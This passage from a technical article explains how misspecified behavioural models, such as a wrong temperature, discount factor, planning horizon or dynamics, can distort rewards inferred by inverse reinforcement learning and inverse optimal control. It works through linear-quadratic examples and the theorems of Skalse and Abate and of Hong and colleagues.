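Economists have met the same problem in data on how much people work. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (Chetty, 2009) finds that workers typically lose less than 1 percent of earnings by ignoring the tax changes that researchers use to estimate how strongly hours of work respond to pay. Small obstacles to changing hours can therefore hide a real preference, and Chetty argues that they can explain why different kinds of studies disagree. Such obstacles matter much less for the decision whether to work at all. That choice is all or nothing,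 so a worker can't get it slightly wrong and lose almost nothing, as she can with her hours.

### When the gain barely depends on the goal

The inferred weight can also be badly wrong without changing sign. If the system is $x'=x+u$, where the state stays constant without control, the same derivation gives $q=k^2/(1-k)$. A gain of 0.90 implies a weight of 8.1, and a gain of 0.95 implies 18.05. If the true weight is 8.1, a controller with gain 0.95 has a cost only 0.28 percent above the minimum, but the observer infers a weight more than twice the true one.

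As the weight increases to infinity, the best gain only rises towards 1, the gain that brings $x$ to zero in one step, so the best gains for all weights above 8.1 lie between 0.90 and 1. A controller with a gain of exactly 1 has a cost 1.1 percent above the minimum, and no finite weight makes it optimal. A controller with a gain of 1.05 overshoots the target slightly and has a cost 2.5 percent above the minimum. The formula then returns a weight of about −22, but for that weight a gain of 1.05 has a higher cost than any nearby gain, so no weight, positive or negative, makes this gain optimal.

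### Restricted and short-sighted controllers

Now suppose the controller's error has a specific cause, a knob that sets the gain only in steps of 0.1. In the first system, with a true weight of 0.05, the best available gain is 1.5. An observer who doesn't know about the knob infers a weight of zero. An observer who knows about it compares 1.5 with the neighbouring settings, 1.4 and 1.6, and concludes that the weight lies between about −0.27 and 0.33. This range is wide, but it includes the true weight.

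A short planning horizon biases the answer in one direction. In receding-horizon control, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again. The true weight is 0.05 throughout the table, and the observer wrongly assumes the controller looks ahead without limit.

| Steps planned ahead | Gain | Cost above the minimum | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
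| 4 | 1.300 | 11% | −0.74 |
| 5 | 1.452 | 0.6% | −0.25 |
| 6 | 1.494 | 0.03% | −0.034 |
| 7 | 1.505 | 0.002% | 0.029 |

With a horizon of three steps or fewer, the controller lets $x$ diverge, because the penalty for being far from the target within that horizon is too small to justify the effort. With six steps, its behaviour is almost perfect, but the inferred weight still has the wrong sign. Even with seven, the inferred weight is more than 40 percent too low. All four controllers have the correct goal, and an observer who knew their horizons could recover it exactly.

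*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) measured the harm from using the wrong planning model. The simulated expert had two state variables and planned ten steps ahead, and each method was given eight state-action pairs from a single run. One method modelled the replanning correctly, another treated the eight actions as one eight-step plan, and a third fitted only the expert's gain. The researchers then used each method to predict what the expert would do at 1,000 new states if it planned only four or two steps ahead.

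With exact data, the correct planning model had mean errors of 0.16 (four steps) and 0.38 (two steps). The wrong planning model had errors of 0.33 and 0.79, and the fitted gain, which copies the behaviour, had errors of 0.70 and 1.86. Even a cost inferred with the wrong model therefore predicted better than copying the behaviour. When Jin and colleagues added 5 percent noise to the recorded actions, the correct model lost most of its advantage over the wrong one, with errors of 0.14 and 0.35 against 0.18 and 0.34. In this one small system, getting the planning model right mattered mainly when the data were clean.

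### Which controllers are optimal for some cost

Kalman's condition requires the return difference to be at least one in size at every frequency. A one-dimensional case shows what it rules out. In continuous time, let $x$ grow at rate $x+u$, with $u=-kx$. Any gain above 1 brings $x$ to zero. At frequency $\omega$, the squared size of the return difference is

$$\left|1+\frac{k}{i\omega-1}\right|^2 = \frac{\omega^2+(k-1)^2}{\omega^2+1}.$$

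For a stabilising gain, this is at least one at every frequency if and only if $k\ge 2$. Gains between 1 and 2 stabilise the system, but no non-negative weight on $x^2$ makes them optimal. Similarly, in our first example, gains between 1 and 3 bring $x$ to zero, but only those from 1.5 up to 2 are optimal for some non-negative weight.

With several states and inputs, we write the control as $u=Kx$ and the dynamics as $\dot x = Ax+Bu$. The cost per unit of time is $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ are the weights. Researchers often fix $R$ to the identity matrix, partly because multiplying all costs by the same number doesn't change which control is optimal. For $K$ to be optimal, $KB$ must then be symmetric, have no positive eigenvalues and have the same rank as $K$. With two or more inputs, symmetry requires pairs of entries in $KB$ to be equal, and almost any error in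 the gain $K$ will make them unequal.

These conditions, which Jameson and Kreindler found in 1973, are necessary but not sufficient, since the resulting $Q$ may vary over time or have negative eigenvalues. Li, Yao and Hu gave the first complete condition for finite-horizon problems in continuous time, with $R$ fixed, in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018). When no cost fits, they compute the cost whose optimal control is closest to the observed one. This is sensible, but a cost can fit the observed control well and still be far from the true cost, as with the gain of 1.49.

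### When the cost is unique

In the one-dimensional examples, each gain corresponds to at most one weight, so the wrong signs are not caused by potential shaping or the other ambiguities that remain even with perfect data. When there are fewer inputs than states, potential shaping does create ambiguity, which adds to the problem.

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, settle the question for infinite-horizon problems with $R$ fixed to the identity. If there are as many independent inputs as states, the gain determines $Q$. If there are fewer, it never does when $Q$ is positive definite (when every departure from the target has a positive cost). Even when $Q$ is not positive definite, uniqueness can fail, as in their example with

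$$x_1' = x_1+u,\qquad x_2' = x_1+x_2.$$

We can think of $x_1$ as a speed and $x_2$ as a position. The true cost is $x_2^2+u^2$, which penalises only position and effort. But for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the cost $\alpha x_1^2+2\alpha x_1x_2+x_2^2+u^2$ leads to the same gain, even though it appears to penalise speed as well. The added terms equal $\alpha\big((x_1+x_2)^2-x_2^2\big)$, which is $\alpha$ times the change in squared position over one step. These changes cancel over time, as in potential shaping, and add nothing to the long-run average cost.

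A finite horizon can remove this ambiguity, because the best gain changes as the task nears its end and those changes give information about the cost. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) proves that the sequence of closed-loop matrices determines $Q$ if the task has at least $n+2$ time points, where $n$ is the number of states. The proof assumes that $R$ is the identity and that the final state has no extra cost.

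Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, show that with fewer inputs than states, an unknown final cost makes shaping possible again, because an observer can move cost between the running total and the final state without changing the best control. They restore uniqueness by assuming that the final cost is a known multiple of $Q$ and that every change in the costs other than rescaling detectably affects the conditions for optimality. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show that when $R$ is the only unknown cost matrix, the gain determines it if and only if the rows of the gain matrix are linearly independent over the whole period.

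More data doesn't always help. Jin and colleagues prove that for a short-horizon planner with purely quadratic costs, a new observation adds no information if its state is a linear combination of states already observed. In their experiment, the unknown cost matrix had three free numbers but the gain had only two, so no amount of data could have identified the cost.

Errors in the assumed dynamics can also reverse the sign of the inferred weight. Suppose an observer sees only the states of the optimal controller in our first example and correctly estimates that $x$ shrinks to 0.492 times its size at every step. If the observer thinks that $x$ would grow by a factor of 2.05 per step without control, rather than the true 2, the inferred weight is −0.026. Geadah and colleagues show that in the infinite-horizon case, state observations alone determine only the closed-loop behaviour and can't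 separate the dynamics from the costs.

### What more data can correct

Real observations contain measurement noise, but the gain can still be estimated consistently, meaning that the estimate converges to the true gain as the number of observed trajectories grows. Zhang and Ringh do this by fitting $Q$ with a convex optimisation problem, which has no false local optima, and then computing the gain implied by the fitted $Q$. The fitted $Q$ itself need not converge to the true $Q$, because many matrices produce the same gain, but the gain is enough to predict the controller in the same system.

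When the cost is unique, an estimator can also recover it. Zhang and colleagues prove that their finite-horizon estimator of $Q$ is consistent. They also note that some popular methods, which look for the cost that least violates the conditions for optimality, are not consistent when the data are noisy. Yu and Ni prove consistency even when the observer must also learn the dynamics, and they bound the error for a finite amount of data. Their bounds depend on three numbers that can be computed from the data: how varied the states are, how much the gain changes over time, and how strongly a change in the costs affects behaviour. If any of these is close to zero, the error can be very large even though the cost is unique. For example, in the system $x'=x+u$ at a gain of 0.90, the costs affect behaviour so weakly that an error of 0.001 in the gain shifts the inferred weight by about 0.1.

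All these consistency results assume that the noise is in the observations and that the controller is exactly optimal. Averaging over many trajectories removes measurement noise, but it can't remove an error that the controller makes every time. If the controller's gain is 1.49, more data brings the estimate closer to 1.49, not to the optimal 1.508. The inferred weight then converges to −0.058, or to zero if the method forbids negative weights. The confidence interval still shrinks, so with enough data the observer becomes almost certain of the wrong weight.

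## Whether small errors in behaviour mean small errors in the inferred reward

A controller with almost minimal costs can be exactly optimal for the opposite goal, as the linear-quadratic example showed. Two papers study whether reward inference is this fragile in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions a small error in the behavioural model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that none of the standard behavioural models guarantees this. These results are compatible because the papers use different measures of distance between rewards and their results apply to different sets of rewards.

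### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries, is not a reliable measure of how differently they rank policies. It can be large when the rankings are identical, as when a reward $R$ is multiplied by 100. In the two-state example with staying and switching, the first two rewards in the table are 13.5 apart, yet they differ only by potential shaping. If the entries of $R$ are small, $R$ and $-R$ are close together even though they rank policies in reverse order.

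Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance instead (short for "standardised reward comparison"). It removes the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, and only then compares:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by shaping and redistribution, pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call it $c(R)$.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, so that only its direction remains. If $c(R)$ is zero, leave it at zero.
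3. Do this for both rewards and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

When neither $c(R_1)$ nor $c(R_2)$ is zero, this gives

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|.$$

Step 1 leaves exactly as many free numbers as a noisy policy supplies.

With only one state, shaping can only add the same constant to every action's reward, so step 1 subtracts the average. The table compares several rewards for three actions with the reward $(2, 1, 0)$. Step 1 changes this reward to $(1, 0, -1)$, and step 2 changes it to $(0.71, 0, -0.71)$.

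| Other reward | After step 1 | After step 2 | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 100, 0) | (100, 0, −100) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 221 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 1, 1.1) | (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) | 1.56 | 1 |

Two rewards at a STARC distance of 0 rank all policies in the same order, and two at a distance of 1 rank them in reverse order. In between, the distance is the sine of half the angle between $c(R_1)$ and $c(R_2)$. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

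This measure is useful because it bounds the harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose we swap one policy for another that $R_2$ rates at least as highly. The loss under $R_1$, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies under $R_1$, is then at most a constant times $d(R_1,R_2)$. The constant depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. A lower bound of the same form also holds, so when the distance is large, some such swap causes a large loss. Skalse and Abate prove in a longer article that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, an older and more widely used measure, has neither property, and redistribution alone can push it almost to its maximum.

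STARC is strict because these bounds cover every pair of policies. In the machine example, raising the reward for replacing the part of a good machine to 1.9 left the best policy unchanged, so someone who only wants the best policy in the original environment would lose nothing by using the altered reward. The STARC distance between the original and altered rewards is still 0.65.

### Why noisy models offer no general guarantee

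Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function $f$ that turns each reward into a policy. The observer assumes $f$, but the controller follows some other function $g$. The observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ with tolerance $\epsilon$ if $R_h$ is always within $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. The definition also requires that, when $f$ is correct, the policy determines the reward to within $\epsilon$, and that $f$ produces every policy $g$ does, though possibly from a different reward.

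Their first theorem identifies the harmless errors under the two noisy models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Either model is robust to $g$ if and only if the controller always acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Apart from shaping, redistribution and scaling, the reward may change by at most about $2\epsilon$ times the length of $c(R)$. The longer article corrected this figure, which was half as large in the original paper. The length of $c(R)$ measures how strongly the controller prefers some policies to others, so weaker preferences mean that only smaller errors are harmless. Exact optimality has no robustness when $\epsilon$ is small, except with a single state and two actions, because even a correct observation is compatible with too many rewards.

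The second theorem gives the condition under which a model tolerates every small error in behaviour. Suppose the controller's policy is always within $\delta$ of the model's prediction. Then the inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one if and only if the model predicts policies more than $\delta$ apart for any two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart.

Suppose first that any two rewards whose predicted policies are within $\delta$ of each other are at most $\epsilon$ apart. The observed policy is within $\delta$ of the policy the model predicts for the true reward, and it is exactly the policy the model predicts for the inferred reward. The two predicted policies are therefore within $\delta$ of each other, so the true and inferred rewards are at most $\epsilon$ apart. Conversely, suppose that two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart have predicted policies within $\delta$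 of each other. Controllers that swap these two policies, and otherwise act as the model predicts, never stray more than $\delta$ from the model. But an observer who sees a controller with one of these rewards will infer the other, which is more than $\epsilon$ away.

So the answer depends on whether distant rewards produce distant policies. The third theorem shows that no continuous model has this property for any $\delta$ above 0 and any $\epsilon$ below 1, the largest possible distance. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the choice probabilities, and both noisy models are continuous.

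The simplest case has one state and two actions. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$, a controller with rewards $(1.01, 0.99)$ chooses the first action 50.5 percent of the time. With rewards $(0.99, 1.01)$, it does so 49.5 percent of the time. The policies are almost the same, but the rewards rank the actions in opposite orders and are at STARC distance 1. A slight habit of pressing the left-hand button could therefore shift behaviour by one percentage point and reverse the inferred preference.

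The general proof follows the same pattern, starting with a reward $R$ that is perpendicular to every reward under which all policies are equally good. For any small positive number $t$, the rewards $tR$ and $-tR$ rank policies in opposite orders, but as $t$ shrinks the rewards get closer together, and so do their policies. Requiring every reward to have the same length doesn't avoid the problem, because we can add the same large shaping term to both rewards, which gives them the required length without changing any ranking. In the example, adding 1 to every entry of $(0.01, -0.01)$ and $(-0.01, 0.01)$ gives two rewards of length 1.41.

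Skalse and Abate point out that a policy estimated from a finite sample also differs slightly from the true one. So no fixed number of observations is enough for every reward. We would need about 40,000 independent choices to put 50.5 percent two standard errors above one half.

### What a minimum strength of preference restores

The third theorem relies entirely on nearly indifferent controllers. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this when explaining the proof, and show that fixing the length of $R$ doesn't help. But that length includes shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour. The length of $c(R)$ better measures how strong the preferences are, and limiting it does help. The argument below follows from the results above but is not one of their theorems.

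Suppose the finite environment, discount factor and temperature are fixed, and every reward $R$ being considered has a $c(R)$ whose length lies between fixed bounds $m>0$ and $M$. Then for every $\epsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that any two of these rewards whose policies are within $\delta$ of each other have a STARC distance of at most $\epsilon$.

Suppose this were false. Then for some $\epsilon$ we could find a sequence of pairs of rewards that are always more than $\epsilon$ apart but whose policies get arbitrarily close. The values of $c(R)$ lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of the pairs converges to a limiting pair. Because the model is continuous, the two limiting rewards have the same policy. A noisy policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so the limiting rewards have the same $c(R)$ and their distance is 0. But the distance varies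 continuously as long as $c(R)$ stays away from zero, so it is also at least $\epsilon$ in the limit, which is a contradiction.

The floor is needed because dividing by the length of $c(R)$ is undefined when that length is zero. With two actions, the floor allows a large tolerance for error. If the controller's rewards for the two actions differ by at least 1 and $\beta=1$, the controller chooses its preferred action at least 73 percent of the time. An observer who picks the closest permitted reward therefore ranks the actions correctly unless the observed frequency is off by more than 23 percentage points.

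The ceiling matters when there are more actions, because the behaviour of a controller with very strong preferences reveals almost nothing about how it ranks the bad ones. Rewards of $(10, 5, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 5)$ are 0.5 apart, but with $\beta=1$ their choice probabilities differ by less than one percentage point for each action. For $(40, 20, 0)$ and $(40, 0, 20)$, the probabilities differ by about two in a billion. So the guarantee exists, but the $\delta$ it allows may be far smaller than any realistic error, and the compactness argument gives no way to calculate it.

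An observer can partly check whether the floor is plausible. Under either noisy model, a controller that is indifferent between all policies chooses every action equally often in every state. If the observed controller's choices are clearly uneven in some state, its preferences are strong compared with its randomness. Skalse and Abate also describe how to use prior knowledge. If the true reward belongs to some set with 95 percent probability, and the method infers only rewards from that set, then any guarantee for that set holds with 95 percent probability overall.

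### Small errors that an adversary could choose

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the reward for reaching a goal. The observer has a model $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ of how people act given $\theta$, but they actually act according to $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)$. The observer chooses the $\tilde\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the model. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared Euclidean distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$, and the difference between the two policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

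The first result is that a small error in the model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any $\varepsilon>0$, people could behave in a way that stays within a divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the model, in every state and for every $\theta$, but makes the squared error in the inferred $\theta$ more than half its largest possible value. Under this behaviour, each recorded action is also the single most likely action in its state.

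The construction uses a $\theta^*$ far from the $\tilde\theta$ that the observer will infer, and a very narrow interval around each recorded action. If the parameter is $\theta^*$, the probability density of the behaviour inside these intervals equals the highest value the model ever reaches. Otherwise, the behaviour follows the model's predictions. The recorded actions are therefore the most likely ones under $\theta^*$, but the observer still infers $\tilde\theta$ because his model doesn't include these spikes in density. With $n$ recorded actions, intervals of width proportional to $\varepsilon/n$ keep the divergence below the limit.

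Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice, since the person's biases have to match the particular actions in the data. Someone who really behaved this way would also almost never produce these data. Each recorded action sits at a peak of the density, but the peaks are so narrow that together they contain almost no probability.

### A bound when the likelihood is curved enough

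Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c>0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where the average on the right is over the states that people actually visit. If $c=0.2$ and the average divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.1 and the error itself at most 0.32. The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the divergence reduces the bound on the error by only about 30 percent.

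With unlimited data, the proof is short. The observer minimises the average of $-\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ over the actions people take. For any $\theta$, this loss equals the entropy of people's choices plus the divergence between those choices and the model's predictions. At $\theta^*$ the divergence is the one in the theorem, and at $\tilde\theta$ it can't be negative. So the loss at $\theta^*$ exceeds the loss at $\tilde\theta$ by at most the divergence in the theorem. Because $\tilde\theta$ minimises the loss and the loss has curvature at least $c$, the loss at $\theta^*$ also exceeds the loss at $\tilde\theta$ by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

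Hong and colleagues assume that both the model and the real behaviour are log-concave, but this argument only needs the model to be. That is an advantage because an observer can check this for the model he has chosen, but can't check how people would behave under rewards they don't have. The adversarial example doesn't contradict the bound, because it relies on data that the person would almost never produce, and the bound averages over the data they do produce.

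The bound covers only the error from using the wrong model, not sampling error, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model, fitted to the same data, would return exactly $\theta^*$.

Log-concavity roughly requires that an action which becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises never becomes attractive again. This can fail even in a very small problem. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid with no randomness or discounting, where going up from the centre is the best action if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is then evidence for two separate ranges of $\theta$, and a slight change in behaviour could move the best fit from one range to the other.

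They also bound the divergence for people who misjudge the transition probabilities or discount the future too heavily. If the transition probabilities a person assumes differ from the true ones by at most $\Delta$, summed over next states, the divergence is at most $2|A|R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, this bound is 75,000 times $\Delta$. Even an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 750, which is too large to rule anything out.

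A more recent bound has a similar form but is less informative about the expert's goal. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) adds a penalty on the reward, with curvature of at least $\mu$. It proves that the distance between the inferred reward and a reference reward is at most the imitation error divided by $\mu$. The imitation error is the difference between how often the imitator and the expert take each action in each state. But the proof also shows that the penalty has zero slope at the reference reward, so the reference is the reward with the smallest penalty, regardless of the expert. If the penalty is the squared size of the reward, the reference is zero everywhere.

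### Experiments with simulated and human biases

Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases lead to large errors in the inferred reward, as in the adversarial example, or limited ones, as in the bound. Their first experiments used three 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and 30 percent of the time it moved in a direction it hadn't chosen. The observer inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. They calculated the agent's state frequencies exactly, so there was no sampling error.

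Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they took dangerous routes to the goal. Others discounted the future too heavily, so they settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which could take 32 values from 0 to 1. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning stood in for the people. Some had learned with the wrong thruster strength, and others had stopped training early. For each setting, the researchers drew ten data sets of 10,000 observations. Small divergences again went with small errors.

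The researchers recorded ten people playing a version of the game with a few discrete actions and trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed a near-optimal policy with the imitation in varying proportions and used the mixture as the observer's model. As the model moved towards the human policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, with no sudden jumps. They found the same pattern when they kept the model near-optimal and varied the simulated player instead.

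These results suggest that ordinary biases need not cause the extreme errors of the adversarial example, but the tests were easy in that each had only one unknown number, which strongly affected what a good player would do. No experiment included a nearly indifferent person or a reward with many parameters, the cases where we would expect the worst errors. The endpoint of the human experiment was also favourable by construction, because the model eventually became the same policy that generated the data.

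### How the two results fit together

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by Euclidean distance. This distance can be small even when the inferred preference is reversed. Suppose a person chooses between two actions, the first with reward $\theta$ and the second with reward 0, where $\theta$ is between −1 and 1 and $\beta=1$. The curvature $c$ is then about 0.197. If $\theta^*=0.02$, the model predicts that she will choose the first action 50.5 percent of the time. If she actually chooses it 49.5 percent of the time, the observer infers $\tilde\theta=-0.02$. The squared error is 0.0016 and the bound of Hong and colleagues is 0.0020, so the theorem holds and the bound is nearly tight. But the observer infers that she prefers the second action when she prefers the first, and the STARC distance is 1.

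The harm from the wrong ranking depends on the scale of the person's rewards. If she is almost indifferent, acting on the wrong ranking lowers her reward by only 0.02 per step. But multiplying her rewards by 100 and dividing $\beta$ by 100 would leave her choices unchanged, and the loss would then be 100 times as large.

Hong and colleagues chose not to measure error by performance because they wanted rewards that could be reused in unknown environments, and some environments can greatly amplify a small difference between two rewards. STARC doesn't solve this problem, since its bounds apply to one transition law and one discount factor at a time.

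Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, since reward shaping alone usually makes this false. Hong and colleagues deliberately set the issue aside and list it as a limitation. The observer can often restore uniqueness by normalising the reward.

The last objection is that strong log-concavity is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* partly answers this for soft-optimal controllers whose reward is a weighted sum of features. It proves that the relevant curvature is zero exactly along changes to the weights that leave behaviour the same. In every other direction the curvature is positive, and it can shrink only at a limited rate as the weights change. So if the observer removes the zero-curvature directions and bounds the weights, the curvature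 of the average loss stays above some positive minimum.

That minimum can be very small, however. In the two-action example, $c$ falls from 0.197 to 0.0066 when $\theta$ can range from −5 to 5, and the factor $2/c$ rises from about 10 to 300. The compactness argument required a ceiling on the strength of preferences for the same reason.

We can combine the two approaches when the parameters are the entries of $c(R)$. If the true $c(R)$ has length $m$ and the inferred one is off by a distance $e$, with $e$ well below $m$, the STARC distance is at most about $e/(2m)$. The bound of Hong and colleagues limits $e$, so it also limits the STARC distance as long as the controller's preferences are strong enough compared with the error. In the two-action example, if $\theta^*$ is 1 instead of 0.02 and the person's behaviour is again one percentage point off, the observer infers 0.95, which gives the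 correct ranking.

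## When the assumed link between goal and behaviour is wrong or unknown

When a controller is nearly indifferent, a tiny gap between its real behaviour and the observer's model can reverse the inferred preference. Such a gap may arise because the observer assumes the wrong amount of randomness, the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition law, or because the model leaves out a bias in the controller.

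More data corrects random errors but not systematic ones, such as those of the controller whose gain was always slightly too low. Suppose replacing a worn part is one unit better than running the worn machine. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$ compares this with the opposite hypothesis, that running is one unit better. Each replacement multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by $e$, and each run divides them by $e$. If the manager's mistakes are random in the way the model assumes, she replaces the part about 73% of the time, and the observer soon reaches the right answer.

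Now suppose she often forgets to check the machine, so she replaces the part only 40 times in 100. She runs the machine the other 60 times, which is 20 more, so the odds are $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one, in favour of the wrong preference. After 200 decisions at the same rate, these odds are squared.

### A wrong temperature

Assuming the wrong temperature is the least harmful mistake. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves a noisy controller's policy unchanged, so an observer who makes this mistake still infers a multiple of the true reward, up to shaping and redistribution. The ranking of policies stays the same, and the scale matters only if someone has to weigh the controller's reward against something else, such as another person's reward.

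Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only mistake an observer can make under either noisy model and still recover the exact ranking of all policies. The temperature may even depend on the reward, for example if the controller chooses more carefully when more is at stake.

An observer who needs only the best policy can tolerate more error in his model of the controller's behaviour. If he assumes the Boltzmann model, he recovers the optimal policies as long as the controller gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the highest probability. For example, he still recovers them if the manager is careful with good machines and careless with worn ones.

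Soft-optimal controllers can break this condition. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives no reward but leads to a choice between three actions that each give a reward of 1 and end the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action is better because it is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.9. But at temperature 1, the bonus for randomness adds $\log 3$, or 1.10, to the value of having three options. The soft action values are then 1 and 1.89, so the controller takes the second action 71 percent of the time, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the second action is better.

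### A wrong discount factor

Mistakes about the discount factor can do much more damage, even though they look equally innocent. Suppose a controller can go from a start to an end directly, for a reward of 1, or through a middle state. Entering the middle state gives no reward, and going from there to the end gives a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour has value 1.8, which is 0.8 more than the direct route. An observer who knows the temperature can work out this difference from how often the controller takes the detour.

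Now suppose he wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91. The controller has only one action in the middle state, so he learns nothing from its behaviour there. If we keep the direct route at 1, any pair of rewards fits if the reward for entering the middle state plus 0.91 times the reward for leaving it equals 1.8.

| Reward for leaving the middle state | Reward for entering it | Advantage of the detour at 0.91 | Advantage of the detour at 0.90 |
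|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 80 | −71 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 200 | −180.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The rows differ by potential shaping. If we raise the reward for leaving by $x$ and lower the reward for entering by $0.91x$, the two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.91. At 0.90 they leave a difference of $-0.01x$, which outweighs everything else if $x$ is large enough. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect with a larger $x$. If the observer were wrong by 0.0001, an $x$ of more than 8,000 would reverse the preference.

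Skalse and Abate use this mechanism to prove a theorem that covers every behavioural model unaffected by potential shaping, including all three standard ones, and every environment where at least one choice affects the next state. If the observer assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, they can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. A distance of 0.5 is the distance between a reward and one under which all policies are equally good.

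The proof has to cover every discount factor we might use to compare the rewards. If we use the true one, the problem is the one in the table, where the observer's candidate rewards all fit his model but rank policies very differently. If we use any other, there are two possible true rewards that lead to the same behaviour but rank policies in nearly opposite ways. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward can't be close to both true rewards.

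This result is less alarming if the observer keeps using his wrong discount factor. In every row of the table, the detour is 0.8 better at 0.91, so planning with 0.91 gives the right choice. The same is true more generally. For a soft-optimal controller with temperature $\alpha$, every candidate reward is $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a shaping term, so the expected discounted reward of any other policy $\pi'$ from a starting state $s_0$ is

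$$v(s_0)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The first term is the same for all policies $\pi'$. The second depends only on the observed policy, the temperature and the discount factor $\gamma$, so a slightly wrong $\gamma$ only slightly changes the weight on later steps. This argument, which is not one of Skalse and Abate's theorems, shows that their result matters in practice when someone infers a reward with one discount factor and optimises it with another, or in a different environment. That could easily happen. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, that it can be hard to establish afterwards which one produced a given policy, and that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

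Restricting the rewards also helps, because the damage requires very large ones. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, changing the discount factor from $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_2$ changes any policy's total by at most

$$R_{\max}\left|\frac{1}{1-\gamma_1}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma_2}\right|.$$

In the example, if all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the detour's advantage at the true discount factor is between 0.70 and 0.89 under every candidate reward. If the observer also knows that entering the middle state gives zero reward, he infers a reward of 1.98 for leaving it, very close to the true value of 2. But the general bound is weak for patient controllers. For example, changing the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 can change a total by as much as $50R_{\max}$. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions as a possible way around their theorem, but warn that they help only if the true reward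 satisfies them.

### A wrong transition law

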